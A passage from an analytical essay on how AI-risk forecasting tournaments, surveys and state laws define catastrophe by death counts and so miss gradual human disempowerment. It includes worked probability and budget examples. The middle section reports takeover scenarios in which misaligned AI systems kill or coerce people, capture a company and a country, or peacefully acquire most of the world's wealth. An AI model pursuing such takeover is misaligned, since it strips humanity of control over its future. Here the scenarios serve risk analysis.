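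Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes this definition and Ord's explanation that the focus on humanity isn't meant to exclude other animals or successors to *Homo sapiens*. A judge applying the definition to a world run by AI might have to decide whether the AI systems were acceptable successors. The general idea is also open to dispute. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether a catastrophe should depend on how the future turns out or on how its prospects look beforehand, and whether what is lost is potential or expected value. A question writer can avoid these problems by counting deaths, which nearly everyone considers bad and most governments already record.

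### The tournament's thresholds

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, defined catastrophe by number of deaths. It rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages and 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts. In the last stage, teams read other teams' forecasts and could revise their own.

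Participants forecast two AI outcomes for 2030, 2050 and 2100. One was human extinction caused by AI, which the organisers defined as the world's population falling below 5,000. The other was a global catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

Both thresholds make a judge's work easier. A judge doesn't have to establish that the last human has died, and could recognise most disasters that kill 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, without exact figures. But because of the five-year window, the definition of catastrophe favours sudden harms even among those that kill. If a disaster killed 1% of the population every year for thirty years, about a quarter of humanity would die (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26), but the toll in any five years would be just under 5%, too few to count as a catastrophe.

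| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI-caused extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The groups' track records don't settle the disagreement either, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

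The experts' median differs by a factor of four between the two death thresholds, and the superforecasters' by nearly six. Neither threshold covers a dystopia in which most people survive. The institute used the 10% threshold again in Wave 9 of its expert panel.

### The attempt to include dystopia

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes the institute's follow-up to the tournament, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree learn to state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. The 22 participants formed two groups of 11. The sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, had given AI-caused extinction by 2100 less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the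 risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. During April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The organisers first wanted a definition of existential catastrophe close to Ord's. Josh Rosenberg, the report's lead author, said in an online discussion after its release that they had interviewed a few experts and debated the wording. They could not find satisfactory resolution criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia, and found it even harder to set criteria for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

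"Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" defines existential catastrophe as human extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counts as unrecoverable if, starting before 2100, either world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the human population stays below 1 million, for at least a million years.

The organisers can't have chosen these criteria because they are quick to check, since they were willing to ask a question with a million-year horizon that nobody could ever score. The criteria's advantage is that they concern dollars and people, and forecasters know in principle what a "yes" would look like. The organisers left dystopia out because they could not specify it, which is a different problem from the need for quick feedback that affects open platforms.

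The GDP criterion hardly allows a catastrophe to count without mass death. One sceptic calculated that an economy below $1 trillion, about 99% smaller than today's, would imply the death of at least 85% of the population, and so lowered their forecast from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had earlier raised it from 0.1%, partly after noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction followed later. The median sceptic's forecast moved only from 0.10% to 0.12% during the whole project.

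The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. One member lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people don't immediately die out, and tentatively put the chance of such a takeover at 10%. The ten points had mostly moved to a bad outcome outside the definition, but a reader who saw only the two forecasts might think this person had become more optimistic about AI.

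### Takeover without extinction or collapse

In the same online discussion, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk he expected from AI takeover. He thought AI would massively expand the economy and that whoever held power would keep some people alive. In that case, neither the GDP criterion nor the population criterion would be met.

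Several of Greenblatt's scenarios are violent. AI systems might kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people while taking over, but leave far more than a million alive and the economy growing. They might keep people alive for their own purposes and force them into activities they never agreed to. Or they might kill nearly everyone but preserve the means of restoring a human population, and later give humanity a moderate amount of resources.

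In other scenarios, AI systems gain power peacefully. Systems that had taken control of an AI company might become partners of a powerful country, come to control that country, and spread their influence through trade and diplomacy. Mass killing would at first offend human allies they still needed, and later they would be too powerful to gain anything from it. Alternatively, AI systems might negotiate legal rights, respect most people's property, and acquire most of the world's wealth and power through their own labour.

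Greenblatt acknowledged that people might not consider the peaceful outcomes so bad, because everyone now alive could have a full life and reasonable resources. He still counted these outcomes as existential catastrophes because humanity would lose control of its long-run future.

His examples complicate the streetlight hypothesis, because a violent takeover can be as sudden as any disaster and still not meet the institute's definition. The tournament's 10% threshold would include a takeover that killed more than about 800 million people within five years, but it would exclude both peaceful ones. In these cases, whether a takeover counts as a catastrophe depends more on how many people die than on how fast it happens.

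Rosenberg replied that advisers from the concerned side had thought a definition covering extinction and unrecoverable collapse would be broad enough. It also seemed to capture much of the risk concerned participants had in mind. As a check, the organisers had asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the groups' forecasts had still differed widely. Limited data also suggested that using this outcome instead would not greatly change which near-term questions participants found informative.

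That is a reasonable defence for a study of why these 22 people disagreed, but how the organisers recruited participants may have made the definition look more complete than it is. They looked for people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Someone who gave AI takeover a 30% chance, and shared Greenblatt's view that the definition covered a quarter of that risk, would have answered 7.5%. The organisers would have been less likely to recruit that person, even though they were very worried about AI.

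Greenblatt also proposed that future questions test whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. To exclude benign handovers, he added that people must either not have intended these systems as their successors or have been seriously mistaken about the systems' aims. The test doesn't require anyone to die, but a judge would have to assess what AI systems could do and what people would have wanted. Greenblatt regretted this complexity. Rosenberg said the institute might consult him when it wrote questions about takeover.

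### The displacement question

The collaboration did include one question about power. Participants estimated by what year, if ever, they would expect to agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". AI's power advantage over humans would also have to be at least as large as the one humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median year was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

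The gap of 405 years arises partly because the groups disagreed about how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant domain. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with the median sceptic giving a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But some sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks to still need people. They also thought robots would take longer to develop, or society would choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

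Rosenberg called the question highly imperfect. It covers futures in which people happily choose to defer to AI advisers, and its answer is unclear if people and AI merge, which some sceptics thought might happen. Several participants did not think displacement was necessarily bad. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in its summary that its definition of takeover may not match people's intuitions about which AI futures are good or bad. Participants were also forecasting their own future opinion, so the question has no outside judge.

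The answers are also hard to convert into probabilities. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never", which may mean only that they thought displacement was less than 50% likely. A sceptic who answered 2450 could have given displacement by 2100 a 1% or a 20% chance.

Despite these faults, the question gives some idea of how much the main one leaves out. A forecaster who answers 2045 thinks displacement by that year is at least 50% likely. If the same forecaster gives existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, they must give at least a 30% chance to futures in which AI has displaced humans and the catastrophe question still resolves as "no". Neither answer shows whether the forecaster thinks most of those futures would be wonderful or terrible.

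### A wider set of bad outcomes

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also surveyed both groups on long-term outcomes, including several in which people survive. The bad outcomes included extinction through deliberate human use of AI, an AI system's intentions or an accident, and a fall in the human population to below half its 2023 level.

In the last two bad outcomes, most people survive but human well-being falls below 4 out of 10. The organisers measured well-being by how people rate their own lives in the median country, which was Bolivia in 2020–2022, with a score of about 5.7. In one outcome, people cause the fall by deliberately misusing AI, for instance to build a global surveillance state. In the other, it results from misalignment, accidents or decentralised effects on society.

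The wider the definition, the higher both groups' estimates. The table compares their final medians for existential catastrophe with their answers about broader outcomes.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 points |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 points |
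| Any of the survey's bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 points |
| Any of the survey's bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 points |

For outcomes by 2100, widening the definition from existential catastrophe to the survey's full set cuts the ratio of the concerned group's estimate to the sceptics' from 167 to less than five, but increases the gap between them by about seven percentage points. The sceptics' estimate rises about 63-fold, while the concerned group's does not quite double.

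80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasises that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. The two groups nearly agree over that period as much because of the longer horizon as because of the broader definition. The concerned group put 35% on a bad outcome before 2100, 3% on one in the following century and 1% on one between 2200 and 3023. The sceptics' figures for the same periods were 7.6%, 12% and 20%.

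The sceptics were mostly concerned about misery this century. Their median was 4% for low well-being caused by deliberate misuse and 2.5% for low well-being that nobody intended, compared with 2% and 1% in the concerned group. The sceptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction were all 0.03% or lower. They were more pessimistic than the concerned group about the outcomes closest to dystopia, but their answer of 0.12% on existential catastrophe did not show this.

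The samples are small, and the organisers had to discard one sceptic's answers on well-being because of a mistake in the wording. Still, the survey is evidence that a question writer can specify at least one kind of dystopia with an existing statistic.

However, a low well-being score is not the same as disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of permanent disempowerment allows for material prosperity, and people who had lost all influence might be content. If they rated their lives above 8 out of 10, they would fall in the survey's best category, for which the concerned group's median forecast was 38%. A miserable decade followed by recovery could also meet the survey's criterion without being an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense.

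### Working out what a definition leaves out

Coverage is the share of the probability of all the bad outcomes of concern that a given definition captures. Write *p* for the published probability, *c* for coverage and *T* for the total probability of the outcomes of concern. If every outcome that meets the definition is also of concern, then *p* = *c* × *T*, and so:

T = p / c

A forecaster who answers 5% and thinks the definition covers a quarter of the danger would put the total danger at 20%. The table applies the formula to the sceptics' and the concerned group's median forecasts of existential catastrophe, and to the tournament experts' median forecast of extinction.

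| Coverage | Sceptics, *p* = 0.12% | Tournament experts, *p* = 3% | Concerned group, *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12% | 3% | 20% |
| 75% | 0.16% | 4% | 27% |
| 50% | 0.24% | 6% | 40% |
| 25% | 0.48% | 12% | 80% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 30% | impossible |

The last entry is impossible because it would be 200%, and a total cannot exceed 100%. Coverage therefore cannot be lower than the published probability, so people with high forecasts have less room to claim that a question missed most of what worries them.

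Sienicki and Sienicki reach a similar result by dividing existential risk into two parts, the probability of an existential outcome with a civilization-scale catastrophe and the probability of an existential outcome without one, such as gradual disempowerment. They point out that leaving out the second part means assuming its probability is zero.

Their calculation also shows how a death count can overstate existential risk, since humanity might recover from a catastrophe that killed 10% of people. If *Q* is the chance of avoiding every existential outcome after a catastrophe, the existential risk from catastrophes is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by (1 − *Q*). With the tournament experts' 12% and an illustrative *Q* of 75%, that risk is 3%. The death count then overstates total existential risk if the risk without a catastrophe is small enough.

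Coverage varies between forecasters because they disagree about how AI would do harm and about which outcomes are bad. The concerned participant who put 55% on existential catastrophe and 10% on a takeover without extinction had coverage of about 85% for the two together (55/65). Greenblatt's was about 25%. Someone who sees nothing wrong with AI systems peacefully earning most of the world's wealth would have higher coverage than Greenblatt, even if both expected the same future.

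If the survey's bad outcomes by 2100 cover everything each group worries about, the definition of existential catastrophe captures roughly 57% of that for the concerned group (20/35) and 1.6% for the sceptics (0.12/7.6). Medians on different questions may come from different people, so neither figure describes any particular forecaster. But the difference is too large for a single correction to work for both groups. Dividing the sceptics' 0.12% by the concerned group's share would raise it to only 0.21%, far below the 7.6% they gave for bad outcomes, while dividing the concerned group's 20% by the sceptics' share would give a probability of more than 1,000%.

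Greenblatt's figure of one quarter doesn't fit the concerned group's forecasts either. It would imply a total catastrophe probability of 80%. The group's median forecasts were 12% that powerful AI won't be developed by 2100 and 4% that it will be developed but not widely used, which leaves about 84% for futures where it is widely used. Almost all of those futures would have to be catastrophes, including those in which people rate their lives above 8 out of 10.

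Dividing by an average coverage can give the wrong average total even when forecasters give the same answer. Suppose two people both say 5%, but one has a coverage of 100% and the other 25%. Their totals are 5% and 20%, which average 12.5%, but dividing 5% by their average coverage of 62.5% gives only 8%. To find the totals, an organiser has to ask each person about the wider set of outcomes, as the long-term survey did and as other surveys do by combining extinction and disempowerment in one question.

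None of these figures measures how much gradual disempowerment a death count misses. Greenblatt's estimate of a quarter concerns AI takeover, whether violent or peaceful. He treated totalitarian lock-in and humanity "going collectively insane" as separate risks that the institute's definition would probably miss too. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require any AI system to seek power. Someone who accepted Greenblatt's estimate could therefore believe that gradual disempowerment accounts for almost none of the missing three-quarters, or that it is an additional danger outside them.

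## Whether the probabilities skew priorities

A forecast that leaves out gradual disempowerment does damage only when someone relies on it to make a decision, such as a funder choosing between research proposals, a civil servant drafting rules, or a graduate choosing a career. They could go wrong in three ways, each with its own remedy.

### From a lopsided portfolio to a bad decision

It is a mistake to treat an outcome with no published probability as if its probability were zero, but a funder who lists risks in a spreadsheet can do so without noticing by leaving out a row. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an omitted term amounts to a zero. That is correct as arithmetic, but people may not read a blank that way, and some may assume that an unmeasured danger is worse than a measured one. To find out, a researcher could give grant-makers three versions of the same briefing, with disempowerment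 missing, marked "unknown" or given a figure, and compare how they divide a budget. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament recorded what forecasters believed but not what readers did with the results, so its data can't be used to answer this question.

Another mistake is to read a low probability of sudden catastrophe as a low total risk. The probability may be accurate, but the reader forgets that it covers only sudden catastrophe. Researchers could test for this mistake by showing people a published forecast and asking them to estimate the chance that AI causes a permanent disaster of any kind. If even people who take gradual harms seriously gave answers close to the published figure, they would probably be mistaking the risk of sudden catastrophe for the total risk.

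Specialists, at least, can avoid this, though a minister reading a one-line summary would probably find it harder. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the 272-expert survey, cites the tournament's 3% and correctly calls it a chance of human extinction. It also warns that the tournament's catastrophe forecasts are hard to compare with the survey's, because the tournament set a far higher death threshold. It omits that the 3% came from the tournament's AI experts and that the tournament's superforecasters gave 0.38%.

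People may understand what a forecast omits and still give more attention and money to whatever has a number. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments on this tendency, in which more than 23,000 participants chose between options that each had a different advantage. In one, 1,000 people chose between a better-rated hotel and a cheaper one. The better-rated hotel was picked by 51.6% of people when ratings appeared as numbers and prices as rows of cash symbols, but by only 33.0% when prices appeared as numbers and ratings as rows of stars.

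The same shift appeared in hiring tasks with real payments and in real donations to charity. Chang and colleagues think it happens mainly because numbers are easy to compare, and the effect weakened when the numbers were harder to process. They also tested whether people took a number as a sign that the attribute mattered more, and found no evidence that they did.

The experiments don't apply directly to AI risk. Both hotels had a price and a rating, and only the format changed, whereas a funder comparing two AI dangers may find a probability for only one. It is also unclear whether a published probability would raise or lower spending. Someone who reads the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate might spend less on preventing extinction than someone who has read only a vivid description of it. Researchers could get better evidence by finding a risk whose first probability was published on a known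 date, then comparing the change in its funding with the change for a similar risk that still had no probability.

Publishing even a rough estimate for disempowerment would correct the assumption that a risk without an estimate is zero. Stating clearly what a forecast covers would help readers who mistake it for the total risk. Neither would necessarily help people who are drawn to risks that have numbers, because a rough estimate with a wide range is harder to compare than a single figure for deaths.

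### Dividing a budget

The effect of a missing probability depends on what else a funder considers. Suppose forecasters put the chance of AI causing a mass-death event at 5%, and nobody has published a probability for disempowerment. A funder divides $100 million between the two dangers in proportion to their probabilities. If the funder guesses that the probability of disempowerment is *q* per cent, disempowerment gets *q* / (5 + *q*) of the budget.

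Four funders who have read the same forecast give disempowerment different amounts depending on the value they assign to *q*: nothing at 0, about $17 million at 1%, $50 million at 5%, and $80 million at 20%.

Few funders should stop at probability, though. As Saeri and colleagues explain, the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to put effort into each risk in proportion to its expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. A funder would also care about tractability, meaning how much of a risk a given amount of work removes. With *p* for probability, *s* for severity and *t* for tractability, each danger then gets a share of the budget proportional to:

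p × s × t

Spending in proportion to *p* × *s* × *t* is the best possible split if each doubling of spending on a danger removes the same fraction of it. Each extra dollar spent on a danger then does less good than the one before, and under this split the last dollar spent on each danger does equal good.

The table gives disempowerment's share of the budget under two invented assumptions. One is that disempowerment would be ten times as bad as the mass-death event, perhaps because humanity could recover from the deaths but not from the loss of influence. The other is that preventing mass death is eight times as tractable, in line with Duvenaud's view that progress on gradual disempowerment is much harder.

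| Guess for disempowerment | Probability only | Disempowerment ten times as severe | Mass death eight times as tractable | Both assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 17% | 67% | 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 50% | 91% | 11% | 56% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% | 33% | 83% |

A funder who thinks disempowerment has a 1% chance would still give two-thirds of the money to preventing it if it were ten times as severe as mass death. If the funder put the chance at 20%, two-thirds would go to preventing mass death if that work were eight times as tractable. The severity figure is especially open to dispute, since people who expect to live comfortably without much influence might consider disempowerment less severe than mass death.

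The row for 0% never changes, because no severity or tractability can make up for a probability of zero. Better information about severity and tractability can offset a bad nonzero guess at the probability, but not a missing estimate that someone has recorded as zero without saying so.

The best use of a funder's money also depends on what others already spend. Suppose others spend $90 million on preventing mass death and nothing on preventing disempowerment, and a new funder has $10 million. The funder puts mass death at 5% and disempowerment at 1%, and considers them equally severe and tractable. The ideal split of the combined $100 million would give disempowerment about $17 million, so the new funder should spend the whole $10 million on it, even though mass death seems five times as likely.

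If returns don't diminish, the funder should put everything into whichever danger has the larger product. Guesses of 0% and 1% then lead to the same decision, while a guess of 20% reverses it. Whether a missing number changes the decision depends on how close the two options were without it.

In a study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave AI-driven concentration of power, a slower danger, an average 18% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody takes extra precautions, compared with 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. If a budget were divided between the two in proportion to those probabilities, concentration of power would get 46%. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so even the ranking of the two risks is uncertain.

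The experts also gave estimates for a world in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Their estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 11% for concentration of power and 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, reductions of roughly 39% and 43%. Those reductions are far too similar to indicate an eightfold difference in tractability. However, Saeri and colleagues did not ask about tractability directly, and experts may have pictured different policies for each risk.

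Severity is harder to judge from this survey. Its scale put authoritarian lock-in and more than a million deaths in the same category, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that more than 100 million deaths might be a closer equivalent. They add that their thresholds may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social and economic change, and this could have affected the answers.

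### What specialists want more work on

Attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field of existential risk, wanted more money for something other than the dangers that forecasters ask about most. If priorities simply followed published probabilities, people who know those probabilities well would want more money for those dangers. The organisers surveyed the attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

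The organisers asked whether the existential-risk community should devote more or fewer resources to each of several risks "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Work on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more of it. Work on takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, but those who expected it later favoured less, strongly enough to make the overall average negative.

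The negative score is consistent with attendees considering misaligned AI a very serious danger. Like the funder with $10 million, they may have thought it was already better funded than the alternatives. Some respondents commented that they had based their answers mainly on neglect.

Critics in an online discussion of the results objected to the sample. One said the organisers had invited people who largely shared a set of ideas, and guessed that this group represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Influential attendees had also circulated memos calling for more work on human takeover, and the organisers had put some of these memos on the reading list. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees later voted on which memos got prominence, but accepted that the effect was real.

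The same critic pointed out that the question was ambiguous. Some respondents may have wanted more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget in which more for one risk meant less for another. The gap between the two scores is therefore more informative than either score alone, but it reflects the views of one influential group rather than the whole field.

Even at face value, the result concerns a different risk from gradual disempowerment. In an AI-enabled human takeover, a person or small group deliberately uses AI to seize and keep power. The AI systems may obey their owners perfectly, and a coup could have an exact date. Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it, and it could leave even presidents and company directors with little control. The two are related, since a ruler who no longer needs soldiers or taxpayers is easier to install and harder to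 remove. But a safeguard against coups, such as a rule that no individual may secretly command a company's AI systems, would do little about an economy that no longer needs workers.

The Summit survey is therefore good evidence that at least some specialists look beyond death counts, but much weaker evidence that they give slow harms enough weight. The answers to another question by Saeri and colleagues are more relevant. They asked all their experts to choose the three risks that most worried them over five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and concentration of power came second, with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, a risk that could easily grow slowly, ranked eighth among these worries but only 20th by estimated severity. Experts' concerns evidently did not just follow the severity ratings. However, the two rankings come from partly different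 groups, because each expert rated severity only for risks in their own field.

Foreign-policy specialists also worry about slow political change. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, surveyed its members and people from partner institutes between 30 April and 16 June 2026 about AI and world order in 2035. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses in the full results, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, though about a third covered only the first two of the survey's four sections. Only 5% of respondents thought domestic institutions would keep pace with AI, and the top concerns were job displacement, democratic backsliding and powerful AI firms capturing their regulators.

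Those concerns are weaker evidence against streetlight bias than they seem. CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* asked where the failure of institutions to adapt was most likely to cause social or political instability. Respondents could choose democratic backsliding, labour disruption, regulatory capture or courts unable to deal with AI harms, or write in something else. Three of the four listed answers became the "top concerns". Nobody had to weigh them against a pandemic or a rogue AI system, so the survey cannot show which kind of danger these experts would put first. The respondents were also mostly based in North America, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or over.

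The CFR results suggest another reason why sudden events attract attention. More than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make international governance more coherent. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, describe this as the most likely trigger for change, but respondents rated only the effect each event would have if it happened, not how likely it was. They still expected governments to respond to a shock. A slow loss of influence might never produce one, though 44% thought large protests against AI, over issues such as lost jobs and energy costs, would also make governance more coherent.

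### Whether anyone acts on forecasts

If forecasts don't influence decisions, they can't distort them, and one critic's argument suggests that they have little influence. In a 2026 online debate about funding, a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold argued that forecasting had become a hobby that felt like useful work. They estimated that donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, had spent nearly $100 million on it. The movement could point to hens freed from cages and lives saved from malaria, but the critic could find no comparable example of a decision that forecasts had clearly improved.

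Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that much of its influence is confidential. He said its work had informed AI companies' policies on developing more capable systems and had reached senior US national security officials. His main public example was a funding decision by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Participants in the institute's 2022 tournament had predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top scores on most existing tests, and that forecast helped persuade the funder to invite proposals for better ones. Rosenberg also argued that forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive influence many people's careers. He conceded that the impact of forecasting research was still far short of his hopes.

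The critic was unconvinced, and warned that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will tend to overrate it. The critic wanted an estimate of how much a decision was worth and how much a forecast had changed it, and offered to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the private cases. Another participant objected that a forecast can influence a decision without improving it.

That last objection matters most for streetlight bias. Anyone who defends forecasting as influential has to accept that a lopsided set of forecasts could do harm. If the critic is right that forecasts have little influence, they distort priorities little, and the main complaint against them is wasted money.

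Forecasts have consequences where organisations act on them directly. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues, 2025) describes shops that reorder stock automatically according to predicted demand. It also includes a data scientist's account of how flawed forecasts contributed to the collapse of Target's Canadian business, which lost $2.1 billion and closed 133 stores. A forecast of extinction does not automatically trigger a funding decision, and a funder who reads one will normally also consider arguments, advice and the available applicants.

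Rosenberg's public example also doesn't involve a probability of catastrophe. The forecasts that helped persuade Coefficient Giving concerned AI capabilities, the subject that dominated the platform questions McCaslin and colleagues counted. His institute's direct work with decision-makers has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks and the safeguards against them. A company could therefore have detailed forecasts about when a model might help someone make a weapon, but no comparable ones about when its products might start to erode human influence. An unbalanced set of forecasts could plausibly influence an important decision in this way, but the public evidence doesn't show that any company would have acted differently with a more balanced set.

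### Which came first

The institute may also concentrate on biological and cyber risks because its clients were already worried about them. AI companies and the EU's code of practice for AI track both, so an organisation that wants to be useful will ask about them. On this view, the choice of questions reflects existing priorities, and critics are wrong to treat it as the cause of those priorities.

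There are good reasons to think that forecasting questions follow existing concerns. Rosenberg and colleagues built their adversarial collaboration around existential catastrophe because people already disagreed about it. In February 2026, the Summit attendees called for more work on authoritarian takeover, and in May the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about authoritarian backsliding. That order fits the idea, but it doesn't establish that the call led to the question.

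Funding priorities and forecasts could still influence each other. A funder worried about bioweapons might pay for forecasts about them, other funders might see the results and give money to the same cause, and the larger field might then commission more forecasts. To separate the effect of the forecasts from that of the original worry, researchers would need to find cases where the questions changed for an unrelated reason, such as a platform dropping a category to save staff time, and check whether funding changed afterwards.

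### Worries that cannot be tested

Some people would defend the imbalance because anyone can invent a vague danger and never have to admit a mistake, like the pundits whom forecasting tournaments were meant to hold to account. If funders gave every untestable worry the same weight as a testable one, they would reward people for keeping their fears vague.

This is a fair reason to ask for clearer arguments and to distrust precise estimates, but it doesn't show that the probability is low. Suppose a funder considers a 1%, 5% and 20% chance of disempowerment equally plausible. The average is about 8.7%, higher than the 5% for mass death in the earlier example. Someone who thinks vague fears rarely come true can give more weight to the 1%, but they are then making an estimate too and have to defend it.

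Forecasts of sudden harms can be as untestable as forecasts of slow ones, since nobody could score a correct forecast of human extinction. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks with no historical record, including misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities as well as concentration of power. To be consistent, a funder who discounted untestable dangers would also have to discount most of the extreme sudden ones.

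A more practical version of the objection is that funders would lack feedback. If nobody can tell whether human influence is declining, a funder can't tell whether a grant to protect it has worked, and may support useless projects for years. That is a reason to lower the estimate of tractability or to pay for better measurements first. The budget formula can account for this problem without changing the probability.

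### When a slow loss ends suddenly

The published probabilities may also cover more of the gradual danger than they seem to. Duvenaud expects some gradual disempowerment to come before a more sudden failure or takeover. If forecasters share this view, their probabilities of mass death already include futures in which people gradually lose influence first.

Anyone who then added a separate probability for disempowerment would count those futures twice. Suppose mass death and disempowerment each have a 5% chance, and there is a 2% chance that people lose their influence and then die in large numbers. The chance of at least one of the two outcomes is 5 + 5 − 2 = 8%, not 10%. Leaving out the probability of disempowerment understates the total by less when the overlap is larger.

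Accounting for the overlap makes the total more accurate, but the probability of the last event in a chain doesn't show a funder where to intervene. A funder who sees only the 5% probability of mass death might pay for stronger defences against the final attack, when it would have been easier to keep people in charge of essential institutions twenty years earlier. In this example, successful work against gradual disempowerment would address all 5 points of that risk, including the 2 that would otherwise end in mass death. In the futures Greenblatt described in which AI systems acquire power peacefully, there is no sudden disaster to forecast.

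### Death counts in law

Legislators have adopted thresholds much like the forecasters', though they don't have to score predictions. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

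The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A thousand separate accidents that killed ten people each would not meet this definition, and a loss of human influence over thirty years would meet almost none of its conditions.

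This preference for countable, sudden harm did not depend on a forecasting tournament. The law's findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and they cite a report the governor commissioned and testimony at legislative hearings, but no probability forecasts. Lawyers have their own reasons to want clear thresholds, since a developer must be able to recognise a critical safety incident to report it within the required 15 days.

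The exact numbers changed during the legislative process. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's similar RAISE Act also began with a threshold of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York later amended its law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the two states now define catastrophic risk the same way. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

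However, the laws are not fully independent evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the Secure AI Project among the bill's sponsors, and AI safety groups and Anthropic among its supporters. People in these circles may know the forecasts well, and the same fear of sudden disaster could have shaped both the laws and the forecasting questions. The case for a shared practical cause is still fairly strong, because courts and forecast judges both need rules that other people can check. If that need shaped both, better forecasting questions alone would not bring slow harms into such laws. California's definition may also last, because SB 53's required annual review covers which models and developers count as "frontier" but not the harm threshold.

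Lawmakers do regulate less dramatic harms under other headings. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception. Such harms can build up slowly over millions of decisions, but each decision affects an identifiable person. A rejected job applicant can challenge an employer's biased software, while a citizen whose vote has gradually come to matter less has no single decision to challenge in court.

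## Forecasting slow trends and clusters of indicators

The simplest reply to the critics is that slow change can be forecast as a series of numbers. Forecasters can be asked what share of a democracy's revenue will come from taxes on wages in 2030, 2035 and 2040, which avoids having to decide when it stopped responding to its citizens. They can give the probability that the share falls below, say, 40% in each of those years, and these forecasts can be graded with the usual Brier score. The expert panel's forecasts of authoritarian states and cybercrime losses already work roughly this way. The reply holds only if people can forecast such numbers over decades and the numbers track human influence.

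### Forecasts over 25 years

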